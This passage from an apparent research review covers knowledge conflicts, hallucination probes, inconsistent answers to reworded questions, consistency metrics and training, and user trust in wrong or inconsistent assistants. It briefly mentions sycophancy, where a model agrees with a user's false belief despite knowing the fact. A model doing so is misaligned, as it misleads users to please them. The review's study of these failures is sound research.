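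The researchers then gave LLaMA questions with answers written by other models, and tested whether the conflict probes could pick out the hallucinated answers. The probes did about as well as chance. Their AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random sound one, stayed close to 0.5.

Accuracy reached about 65% at a few layers, but it can be misleading because every answer in Mu-SHROOM, one of the three test sets, is a hallucination. A probe that labelled everything a conflict would score 100% on that set. Similar accuracy across Mu-SHROOM's 14 languages therefore shows only that the probes labelled a similar share of answers as conflicts in each language, although Laraspata and colleagues took it as a sign that the method is robust.

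For the reverse test, they trained probes to detect hallucinations in Falcon-7B's answers to trivia questions and applied them to NQ-Swap. The table shows the results for probes that used Falcon's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next word:

| What the probe had to detect | Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | TriviaQA | 62.6% | 0.655 |
| Conflicts | NQ-Swap | 51.9% | 0.517 |

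Probes on Falcon's internal layers also stayed near chance on conflicts, with occasional peaks of about 55%. But the hallucination probes were already weak, so their accuracy could not have dropped much.

Laraspata and colleagues conclude that the internal patterns of conflict can't fully explain those of hallucination. Their evidence is limited because they tested one model in each direction, and both are now old. LLaMA also processed hallucinations written by other models instead of producing its own. This last limitation may matter less than it seems, since *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes can detect hallucinations in other models' text.

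A more serious problem is that a false answer conflicts with a model's knowledge only if the model knows the true one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested the closely related Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Swap. The model gave no correct answer in six attempts on 64.4% of the questions. Many of the altered passages in NQ-Swap may therefore not have contradicted anything LLaMA or Falcon knew.

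The probes trained on questions with passages also had to work on a new kind of prompt, questions with answers, and such a change can make a probe fail even when the phenomenon stays the same. Laraspata and colleagues didn't check whether their hallucination probes worked on a different set of hallucinations. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. A simple probe on LLaMA-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.80 on the dataset used to train it, but 0.51 on another.

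Even the 0.80 score may come largely from a shortcut. Hallucinations in the first dataset were most common when the task was to turn structured data into text. A rule that flagged every answer from that task scored 0.71.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) and *PARALLAX* (2026) also found that probes transfer poorly. In *PARALLAX*, two probing methods averaged an AUROC of about 0.88 on HaluBench, one of the test sets that Laraspata and colleagues used. So LLaMA's activity on HaluBench may well have contained a signal of hallucination that the conflict probes had not learned to recognise.

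Even a flawless version of the study would not contradict the planted-conflict experiments, because conflicts can cause errors without predicting which answers are wrong. Suppose the shop's agent answers 100 questions with both returns pages in its context and gets 50 wrong. A perfect conflict detector would flag all 100, so it couldn't separate the wrong answers from the right ones, and its AUROC for errors would be 0.5. Removing the old page might still prevent all 50 errors.

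### Conflict as a warning of hallucination

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicts between a model's knowledge and retrieved text as "often precursors to hallucinations". Its method trains a model to answer when either source has the answer and to abstain when neither does. It adds two small classifiers, one using the model's activity when it reads the question with the retrieved passages and the other using its activity when it reads the question alone. Each classifier assigns some belief to "supported" (the passages contain the answer) and some to "unsupported", and leaves the rest undecided.

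The conflict score, κ, multiplies the beliefs that the two classifiers place on opposite options. Suppose the question-only classifier gives 0.7 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", while the one with passages gives 0.2 and 0.6. Then

κ = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.44.

Hossain and colleagues use the same conflict calculation to compare passages. The score stays low if either classifier has high uncertainty. During training, an example gets more weight when κ is high and the classifier with passages has low uncertainty. That uncertainty is 0.2 here, so the example's weight is 1 + 0.44 × (1 − 0.2), or about 1.35.

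The score doesn't directly measure whether two sources give different answers. "Supported" covers every case where the passages contain the right answer, whether or not the model has learned it. If the shop's model had learned 30 days and then retrieved the new page, both classifiers could classify the question as supported, in which case κ would be close to zero despite the conflict.

ERA improved the balance between answering and abstaining. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the two, it scored 0.545 with Qwen3-8B and 0.604 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.465 and 0.524 for an earlier method that also trains models to abstain. Performance fell when the researchers removed the question-only classifier or replaced κ with a learned weight, which suggests that κ is useful in training. But Shin and colleagues don't report whether answers with a high κ are wrong more often, and κ can't be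 called a warning of hallucination without that evidence.

### Hallucination without a conflict

Models also hallucinate when no sources disagree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that standard training would produce errors even if the training text contained no false statements, and therefore no contradictions. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it indicates how many other birthdays the text leaves out.

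This result applies to models before post-training, when their confidence roughly matches their accuracy. A model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. They propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers, so that abstaining scores better on average when confidence is low.

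Some errors come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. A reasoning model from the same company counted letters reliably.

Simhi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA without giving it documents to consult. It failed all six attempts on 30.6% of the questions and succeeded every time on 66.0%. When they repeated the questions it had always answered correctly, with ordinary changes to the prompt, it got 5.2% of them wrong, or 3.4% of all the questions. Missing knowledge therefore produced about nine times as many errors as lapses on known facts. The ratio would probably be lower in an agent that can look up what it doesn't know.

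Other causes of hallucination overlap with knowledge conflict. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes how training on human ratings can contribute to hallucination, because people prefer responses that agree with them. If a user states a false belief and the model agrees even though the correct fact is stored in its parameters, the error comes from that training and is also a badly handled context-memory conflict.

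### Estimating the share of errors due to conflict

Suppose 20% of an agent's queries involve a conflict, and the agent gets 40% of these wrong but only 10% of the rest. In 1,000 queries, it would make 80 errors on the 200 with a conflict and 80 on the other 800. Half of the errors involve a conflict, but the agent would have made 20 of those anyway at the ordinary 10% rate. Conflicts cause the other 60, which is 37.5% of all 160 errors.

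More generally, if *c* is the share of queries with a conflict, *a* the error rate with a conflict and *b* the error rate without one, then

share of errors due to conflict = *c*(*a* − *b*) ÷ [*b* + *c*(*a* − *b*)].

The result changes a great deal with the inputs, as these invented cases show:

| Queries with a conflict | Error rate with a conflict | Error rate without one | Overall error rate | Share of errors due to conflict |
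|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 16% | 37.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 11.5% | 13% |
| 20% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 20% | 40% | 2% | 9.6% | 79% |

In the last case, conflicts account for most of the errors because the agent makes few others.

The formula assumes that queries with a conflict would have the same error rate as the rest if the conflict were removed, but they may be harder for other reasons. In QACC, Liu and colleagues found conflicting search results for almost 40% of "how" questions but only about 20% of "who" questions, and "how" questions often have more complex answers. If the 200 conflict queries in the first example would have had a 25% error rate without the conflicts, conflicts would cause only 30 of the 160 errors, or 19%.

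The share also depends on what would replace the conflicting text. In SourceClash, 74.3% of answers were invalid when the retrieved text conflicted with the skill. The conflict accounts for 71% of those failures when compared with text that restates the skill, but only 9% when compared with no text. An operator could therefore prevent far more errors by replacing a wrong page with a correct one than by only deleting it.

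No published study appears to have measured how often queries in a deployed agent's traffic involve a conflict, how often the agent is wrong with and without one, and how many errors would remain if the conflicts were removed. QACC's 25% is a rough guide to how often conflicts occur, but it comes from benchmark questions and a web search.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives "production frequencies" for failures in retrieval systems, compiled from more than 150 papers. In 40.9% of failures, the system did not retrieve the right material, and in 8.1% the model ignored the retrieved text and answered from memory. The 8.1% figure leaves out the opposite error, in which a model that knows the answer copies an outdated page, so it does not measure the share of failures due to conflict.

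On benchmarks, too, knowledge conflicts account for only some of the errors. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) identifies excessive reliance on the model's own knowledge as the main problem in 46 errors on one dataset, or about 4%, and missed retrieval as the main problem in 180. *REAL* (2026), which tests a system that answers questions about images, attributes 16% of the errors on one benchmark to a failure to handle conflicts and 46% to retrieval. That system already includes a method for resolving conflicts, so conflicts could cause a larger share of errors in a system without one.

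## Why similar questions get different answers

A knowledge conflict can make an agent's answer depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as how a customer words a question. One of the shop's customers might ask "How long do I have to return shoes?" and another "What's the deadline for sending trainers back?" The right answer to both is 14 days. But the questions share few words, so the retriever may find the new returns page for one customer and only the old page for the other.

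Suppose each wording finds the new page with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. The agent answers "14 days" when it has that page and "30 days" when it doesn't. It is then right 70% of the time. Two customers get different answers if only one of their questions finds the page, which can happen in either order:

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

So 42% of pairs of customers get contradictory answers. The chance that four customers all get the right answer is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the chance that all four get the wrong one is under 1%. About three-quarters of groups of four would therefore get a mixture of right and wrong answers.

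An agent can become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. If *p* is the probability that the retriever finds the new page, the share of answer pairs that disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest, at 50%, when *p* is 0.5. Before the retriever could find the new page at all, every customer got the same wrong answer, "30 days". If it then started finding the page half the time, accuracy and disagreement would both rise from 0% to 50%.

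### Different wordings find different documents

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, measures how much of this inconsistency comes from the retriever and how much from the generator. The researchers had a language model write five rewordings of each question and calculated three metrics, each averaged over all pairs of rewordings.

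Let *n* be the number of rewordings, *R*ᵢ the set of documents that the retriever finds for rewording *i*, and *R*₀ the set it finds for the original question. Let sim(*a*, *b*) be the similarity of two answers. The sums run over every pair with *i* < *j*:

- *Document overlap* is [2 ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)] × Σ |*R*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ| ÷ |*R*ᵢ ∪ *R*ⱼ|, the number of documents that two searches share divided by the number they find between them.
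- *Answer agreement with retrieval fixed* is [2 ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)] × Σ sim(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ), where *f*ᵢ is the answer to rewording *i* when the generator reads *R*₀.
- *End-to-end agreement* is [2 ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)] × Σ sim(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), where *y*ᵢ is the answer to rewording *i* when the generator reads *R*ᵢ.

Each search returned five documents. If two searches share two documents, they find eight between them, and the overlap is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. If they share three, it is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. For similarity, the researchers had a larger model judge whether two answers were consistent. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, they found these percentages:

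| Dataset | Document overlap | End-to-end agreement | Agreement with retrieval fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

On TriviaQA, giving every rewording of a question the same documents raised agreement between the answers from 77.8% to 88.5%, which removed about half of the disagreement. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, agreement rose from 48.2% to 69.7%.

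Using the same documents for every rewording of a question raised agreement most where the searches had differed most. On Natural Questions, 31% of questions had a document overlap below 0.2. For these, agreement was 41.5% when each rewording used its own documents and 67.0% when they all used the same ones. For the 24% of questions with an overlap above 0.5, the figures were 64.9% and 69.2%.

These datasets contain no planted contradictions, so the results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from knowledge conflicts. Two searches may lead to different answers because their documents contradict each other, or because one search misses the answer and the model guesses. For longer answers, the judge also had to count two replies as inconsistent if they gave different information, even if both were true.

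Some rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning. When the researchers first reworded HotpotQA questions, one about a person's nationality became one about ethnic background. Showing the correct answer to the model that wrote the rewordings largely solved this problem for the short-answer datasets. The researchers didn't do this for ELI5 and Natural Questions, so agreement on those datasets may look lower than it should.

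### The same documents lead to different answers

In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions and changed the language of the question rather than its wording. They started with facts that appeared in a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia article but not in the English article on the same subject. Each model received both articles in random order and answered the same question in English and in the other language.

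The researchers compared two versions of the English article, one that lacked the fact and one that contained an incompatible version of it, such as a different date or name. They kept only facts newer than a model's training data and dropped any question the model could answer without the articles, so what it had learned in training had little influence.

When the English article lacked the fact, the five closed models did about equally well in either language. The three small open models did 12 to 18 percentage points better when the question was in the language of the article with the answer. When the articles contradicted each other, all eight models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that fact's language than when it was in English.

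The pattern held when the researchers swapped the articles, putting the original fact in English and the altered one in the other language. GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact for 76.5% of English questions but 20.4% of questions in the other language. The closed models were nearly consistent until the researchers added the contradiction, which is strong evidence that a conflict can cause inconsistent answers. A shop that updated its returns page in English but not in French could give English-speaking and French-speaking customers different deadlines.

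Östling and Kurfalı hid single sentences among many news articles and found a much weaker effect of language than Ki and colleagues, who supplied two whole articles, one in each language. The second setup may have made language a more obvious basis for choosing between the articles.

Ki and colleagues reduced the effect by training the open models further, which cut the difference between languages in Llama-3.1-8B from 63.0 to 1.5 points. But the training examples had to identify the correct answer, and the most effective version also needed the wrong one. An operator who hasn't noticed a conflict doesn't have that information. Switching off the eight attention heads most closely linked to the preference required no retraining, but left a difference of about 56 points.

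A closer test of the shop's problem would plant a contradiction and then reword the question within one language, but no such experiment seems to have been published. Rewording could change the answer even if the retriever found the same pages each time, because it can change their ranking and models are sensitive to order. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, found that adding an incorrect document to a correct one made models less certain, especially when the incorrect document came first.

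However, showing a model both sides may sometimes make its answers more consistent. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* tested models that had already read one document for an answer and one against it. As more evidence arrived, these models changed their answers much less often than models that had started with only their own knowledge. If the shop's agent always received both returns pages, its answers might vary less than if it received sometimes one and sometimes the other, though they could still be wrong.

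### Different wordings bring out different memories

A model can also contradict itself without reading any documents. Pham and colleagues trained four small models on contradictory biographies, then examined whether the models still stored the facts they left out of their answers. For about half of the 1,000 people with two biographies, each model completed the test sentence with the detail from the second biography. The researchers then strengthened the 30 attention heads that most favoured the detail from the first. This changed the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, so the models had kept both facts.

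The same intervention worked less well on facts about real people and events, changing between 48% and 78% of answers. Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that settle conflicts in general, but found no good evidence of any. They suggest that separate groups of heads recall each fact, and that the prompt determines which group has the stronger effect. This would explain why wording affects the answer. But they put each person's name in only one randomly chosen sentence pattern, so they didn't test whether a different pattern would have produced the other fact.

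In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in both original and reworded form, without supplying documents. They used automatic checks to remove rewordings that changed the meaning. Average accuracy usually differed by no more than five percentage points between the original questions and the rewordings. But for up to 47% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, the result changed with the wording, for example from right to wrong or from wrong to no answer.

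The difference between these two findings is clearest for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. For 29.7% of the questions, its result depended on the wording. Its overall accuracy was still similar, at 38.3% on the original questions and an average of 37.4% across all wordings, because the questions it got right only in their original form were largely offset by those it got right only when reworded.

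Faghih and colleagues report two more figures to show the variation across wordings that the average hides. Strict accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, and best-case accuracy is the share it answers correctly in at least one. In some cases, best-case accuracy was about 30 points above ordinary accuracy. The researchers interpret this gap as knowledge the model has but can't reliably retrieve. Some of the gap may be luck, since every extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

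Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, but their answers still varied. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, are now old, so current models may vary less. Faghih and colleagues also did not check whether the training text contained contradictions. A model may also answer inconsistently because it barely learned a fact, and the results don't separate this cause from contradictory training text.

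In another test, models reworded each question themselves before answering it. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, six of seven models gave more right answers, but most also gave more wrong ones because they abstained less often. Qwen3-8B's right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. This would make the agent worse for a shop that would prefer no answer to a wrong deadline.

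*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions on which published sources are known to disagree. For example, some websites give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The models were given no sources. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for most of the rest. Models were more likely to give both when the less common account appeared in more web documents.

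They wrote questions in two forms, which helps show whether wording affects the answers. One form named the subject, and the other described it, for example as the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity. The rate at which eight leading models gave both accounts differed between the forms by only 0.65 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. This is some evidence that wording doesn't have a large effect, but the rate, like average accuracy, could stay the same even if the answers to individual questions changed.

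Supplying a document may not settle a disagreement in a model's memory. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* reports that altered passages changed models' answers less for facts that change often than for facts that never change. Facts that change often, such as a shop's returns period, are also the most likely to appear in several versions in the training text. Retrieval may therefore be least effective for the facts that most need it, although the result comes from models of 2024 or earlier.

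### The same question, asked again

An agent may give different answers even when two customers type the same words. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and developers control how random the choice is with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the highest-scoring word, but its answers can still vary. Small rounding differences arise when a server handles many requests at once, and these can change which word scores highest.

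*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, measured this effect by running a coding model twice under the same conditions at a temperature of zero. Between runs, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse. With a second model, 12.7% of tasks changed. These tasks didn't involve conflicting sources. But a rounding difference can change a word only when two candidates have nearly equal scores, and two contradictory facts in a model's memory could produce such a near-tie.

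The timing of a question can matter too, because search tools keep copies of web pages. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested three companies' tools with pages that changed between questions. OpenAI's tool fetched the new version but quoted the old one for about 60% of follow-up questions. xAI's did so for 2% of follow-ups in one test, and Anthropic's never did. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's tool answers from a stored copy and uses the newly fetched page only to update that copy. If so, the first customer to ask after the shop changed its page could get the old deadline and the next customer the new one.

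Two measures describe how an agent performs over repeated runs. The first, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^*k*, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt at a task, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ,

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. With *p* at 0.7 and four attempts, pass@4 is 99% and pass^4 is 24%. A programmer who can test each attempt and keep the best may care more about pass@*k*. A shop whose customers each get one answer should care about pass^*k*.

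Two agents with the same average accuracy can have very different pass^*k* scores. An agent that always succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and always fails on the other three scores 70% on both accuracy and pass^4. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task has the same accuracy but a pass^4 of 24%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, include consistency in a broader framework, alongside robustness, predictability and safety. Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is

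(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It can be calculated from how often pairs of runs disagree, since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 2 × 2*p*(1 − *p*). The returns question shows how the measures relate, with *p* as the chance of the right answer, "14 days":

| Chance of the right answer | Pairs of answers that disagree | Four right in a row (pass^4) | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
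| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 42% | 1% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 24% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 66% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

An agent that tells every customer "30 days" and one that tells every customer "14 days" both get a perfect score for outcome consistency, because the researchers designed the measure to keep reliability separate from accuracy. An operator therefore needs to check both, or use pass^*k*, which is high only when an agent is consistently right.

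Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general tasks involving web browsing and files. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and newer models didn't reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Over the same period, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability. The scores may overstate the agents' consistency, because with only five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 on this measure instead of 0.

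The framework also compares the actions an agent takes in different runs, both by how often it uses each type and by their order. Agents chose similar types of action each time but took them in different orders. When sources conflict, the order could affect the answer, for example if the agent stops searching after finding one returns page.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their behavior varies more. The consistency formula may also contribute, since a weak model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1 for that task.

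The framework measures sensitivity to wording by dividing accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Models differed widely, and the latest were only modestly better. But the ratio can miss much of this sensitivity because it compares averages. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 would score about 0.98 on SimpleQA (37.4 ÷ 38.3), even though its result depended on the wording for nearly a third of the questions.

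### Training a model to agree with itself

The Capital One and Maryland researchers also developed a training method, Con-RAG, that rewards a generator for giving similar answers to different wordings. The method takes six rewordings of a question, retrieves documents for each, and has the model write four answers to each rewording. An answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers for the other rewordings. With *n* rewordings and *g* answers to each, the reward for answer *a*ᵢⱼ, the *j*th answer to rewording *i*, is

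reward = [1 ÷ (*n* − 1)*g*] × Σ sim(*a*ᵢⱼ, *a*ᵤₘ),

where the sum covers every answer *a*ᵤₘ to a different rewording. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above average for their own rewording. Comparing all 24 answers in this way would take 480 comparisons per question. The researchers reduced this to 72 by comparing each answer with only three others, and they measured similarity by counting shared words and phrases, which is much cheaper than using another model as a judge.

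For questions with short answers, they added a second reward for matching the correct answer. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, which need longer answers, they rewarded only similarity and penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is the share of exact matches in the first four rows and a judge's verdict in the last two:

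| Dataset | End-to-end agreement, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% → 91.3% | 56% → 77% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% → 73.6% | 37% → 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% → 77.8% | 28% → 39% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% → 72.3% | 8% → 23% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% → 72.7% | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% → 59.3% | 61% → 59% |

Agreement rose on every dataset, and accuracy rose on all but one. The second reward explains only part of the gain in accuracy. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on TriviaQA with the similarity reward alone, its exact matches still rose from 42% to 51.5%. They suggest that correct answers tend to recur across wordings and documents while hallucinated ones tend to vary, so rewarding agreement usually favours correct answers.

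The MuSiQue results show that answers can agree and still be wrong. After training, 72.3% of pairs of answers agreed, but only 25% of answers contained the correct one, even on a lenient measure. If accuracy was about the same for the rewordings as for the original questions, both answers were right in at most 25% of pairs, so at least 47% of pairs agreed on a wrong answer.

The similarity reward could also reinforce the wrong side of a conflict, because it favors the most common answer. If only 30% of wordings led the shop's agent to the new returns page, "30 days" would earn a higher reward than "14 days", and training would make the agent more likely to give every customer the old deadline.

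*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* acknowledges that its method can produce answers that are consistent but wrong, and that such a system may seem more authoritative. The researchers argue that this is still better than being inconsistent and wrong, because contradictory errors are less predictable. But an agent with conflicting sources is often inconsistent and sometimes right. If the shop's agent correctly told three customers in ten "14 days", making it consistent could mislead those three as well. It would also remove the contradictory answers that might have led staff to the old page.

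## How users respond to wrong and inconsistent answers

The shop's staff could compare transcripts and see that the agent gives two different returns periods, but a customer sees only her own conversation. Suppose again that the agent is right 70% of the time. If she asks once, she has a 30% chance of getting the wrong deadline and can't see a contradiction. If she asks again in different words, there is a 42% chance that the two answers differ. The contradiction can lower her trust only if she notices it and blames the agent rather than her own wording.

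### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate a system. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) measured it by averaging six ratings of qualities such as an AI system's ability and integrity, and used four other ratings to measure whether people wanted to use the system.

To measure reliance, researchers have to observe what people do. The simplest measure is how often a person's final answer matches the system's, but the person may have believed that answer already. Many experiments therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the system's answer and count how often they switch to it. To tell over-reliance from under-reliance, researchers also need to know which answers are right.

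Trust predicts reliance only loosely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people who trusted the system more also followed its advice more (r = 0.425), but differences in trust explained only about 18% of the variation in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an answer. The interface lowered the 26 participants' trust by a little under half a standard deviation but did not significantly change how much they relied on the answers. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence and mentioned its hallucinations, yet relied on it heavily.

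People also misreport how carefully they check answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they fully checked a model's output but had accepted its summaries uncritically. A survey that finds distrust therefore can't show that people have stopped acting on wrong answers.

### Which errors people notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to different flaws in a model's written reasoning. Participants noticed contradictions and invented facts much more often than omissions. Contradictions and invented facts also lowered trust and agreement with the model's verdict, while omissions left both largely unchanged. People who missed a flaw tended to report high trust, perhaps partly because people who already agree with a verdict look less hard for mistakes.

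A contradiction within one explanation is easier to spot than one between two conversations a week apart. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tentatively suggests that contradictions are also harder to find in longer answers. Some users do notice them, such as a ChatGPT user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) who described frequent contradictions on topics from dental care to current events. Comments like this show that contradictions can damage trust, but they can't show how many users miss them, because they come only from people who noticed.

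In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) watched 15 people, none of them security professionals, use a cybersecurity chatbot to set up a work laptop. For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model trained to give sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Participants couldn't search the web.

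Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Lit and colleagues counted participants as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 cases when the advice was meant to be good, but in only 11 of 28 when it was meant to be bad. Four people who gave the chatbot very low trust ratings still followed its advice, and some said they didn't know what else to do. One participant with no experience of firewalls followed the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness".

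Participants' trust depended partly on what they already knew. Most distrusted the advice to turn off the automatic screen lock, which they recognised as unsafe. More of them trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which is also bad but sounds cautious. When the supposedly good chatbot wrongly told some participants that they could use two antivirus programs in certain circumstances, none of them questioned it. Trust fell when it gave wrong directions to a button, because participants could see on the screen that the directions were wrong. Participants reacted to the errors they could see, which were often the least harmful.

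The study had 15 participants and used a simulated laptop, so it can't give a reliable rate for ordinary users, who might check more carefully when protecting their own files. But participants had the same difficulty as the shop's customer, who can't tell from "30 days" alone that the answer comes from an old page.

### When an assistant is repeatedly wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of experiments to test whether people learn to rely less on a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth,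 it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

Some participants received feedback, meaning that they saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the percentage who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question:

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
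|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3 (97 people) | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4 (140 people) | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |

The percentages can be compared within a row, but those from the third experiment can't be compared with those from the first two, because the fifth question was chosen differently. In the first two experiments, it was one the participant had been very unsure about. In the third, it was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Another 217 people in the third experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

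Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how often people followed it. In the second experiment, people followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as often as one that had been right four times. In the third, they followed the always-wrong assistant more often, 48% against 38%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With feedback, they followed the assistant with the good record much more often.

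Feedback showing that the assistant had been right also made people more likely to accept its first error. In the third experiment, everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Among people who had learned that the assistant was right four times, 67% switched, compared with 38% of those who had the same assistant but no feedback. The shop's agent could mislead customers in this way if it answered questions about delivery correctly for months and then took the returns period from an outdated page.

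People sometimes kept following an assistant after noticing its errors. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice on the final question. In the second, participants correctly reported that the always-wrong assistant had made more errors than the always-right one, but followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that, without feedback, people may be sure enough of their own answer to keep it on one question, but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

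People resisted false claims better when they felt sure of the truth. Across the four experiments, someone who was 50% confident was about as likely to accept a false claim as a true one, while someone who was 90% confident was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the true one. People who were more inclined to think hard were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not. The effect of confidence is discouraging for support agents, since customers mostly ask about things they don't know.

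The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. At the first disagreement, before either had a track record, people sided with the model 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and then lose it, rather than building it over time. However, in one of their follow-up comparisons, a good record raised reliance on the model from 74% to 90%, so trust may still have some room to rise.

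These experiments varied the assistant's accuracy but not its consistency. No participant asked the same question twice and compared the answers. The nearest thing to inconsistency was a model abandoning the position it had been arguing for, which happened mostly when that position was false. People then ended up with the model's assigned answer in 8% of disagreements, compared with 71% when the model kept its position. But a model that changed position had moved towards the person's own view, and may have done so because the person argued well. The experiments also lasted a single session, offered no reward for accuracy, and used models that were instructed to persuade and that developers have since replaced.

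### Contradictions, explanations and sources

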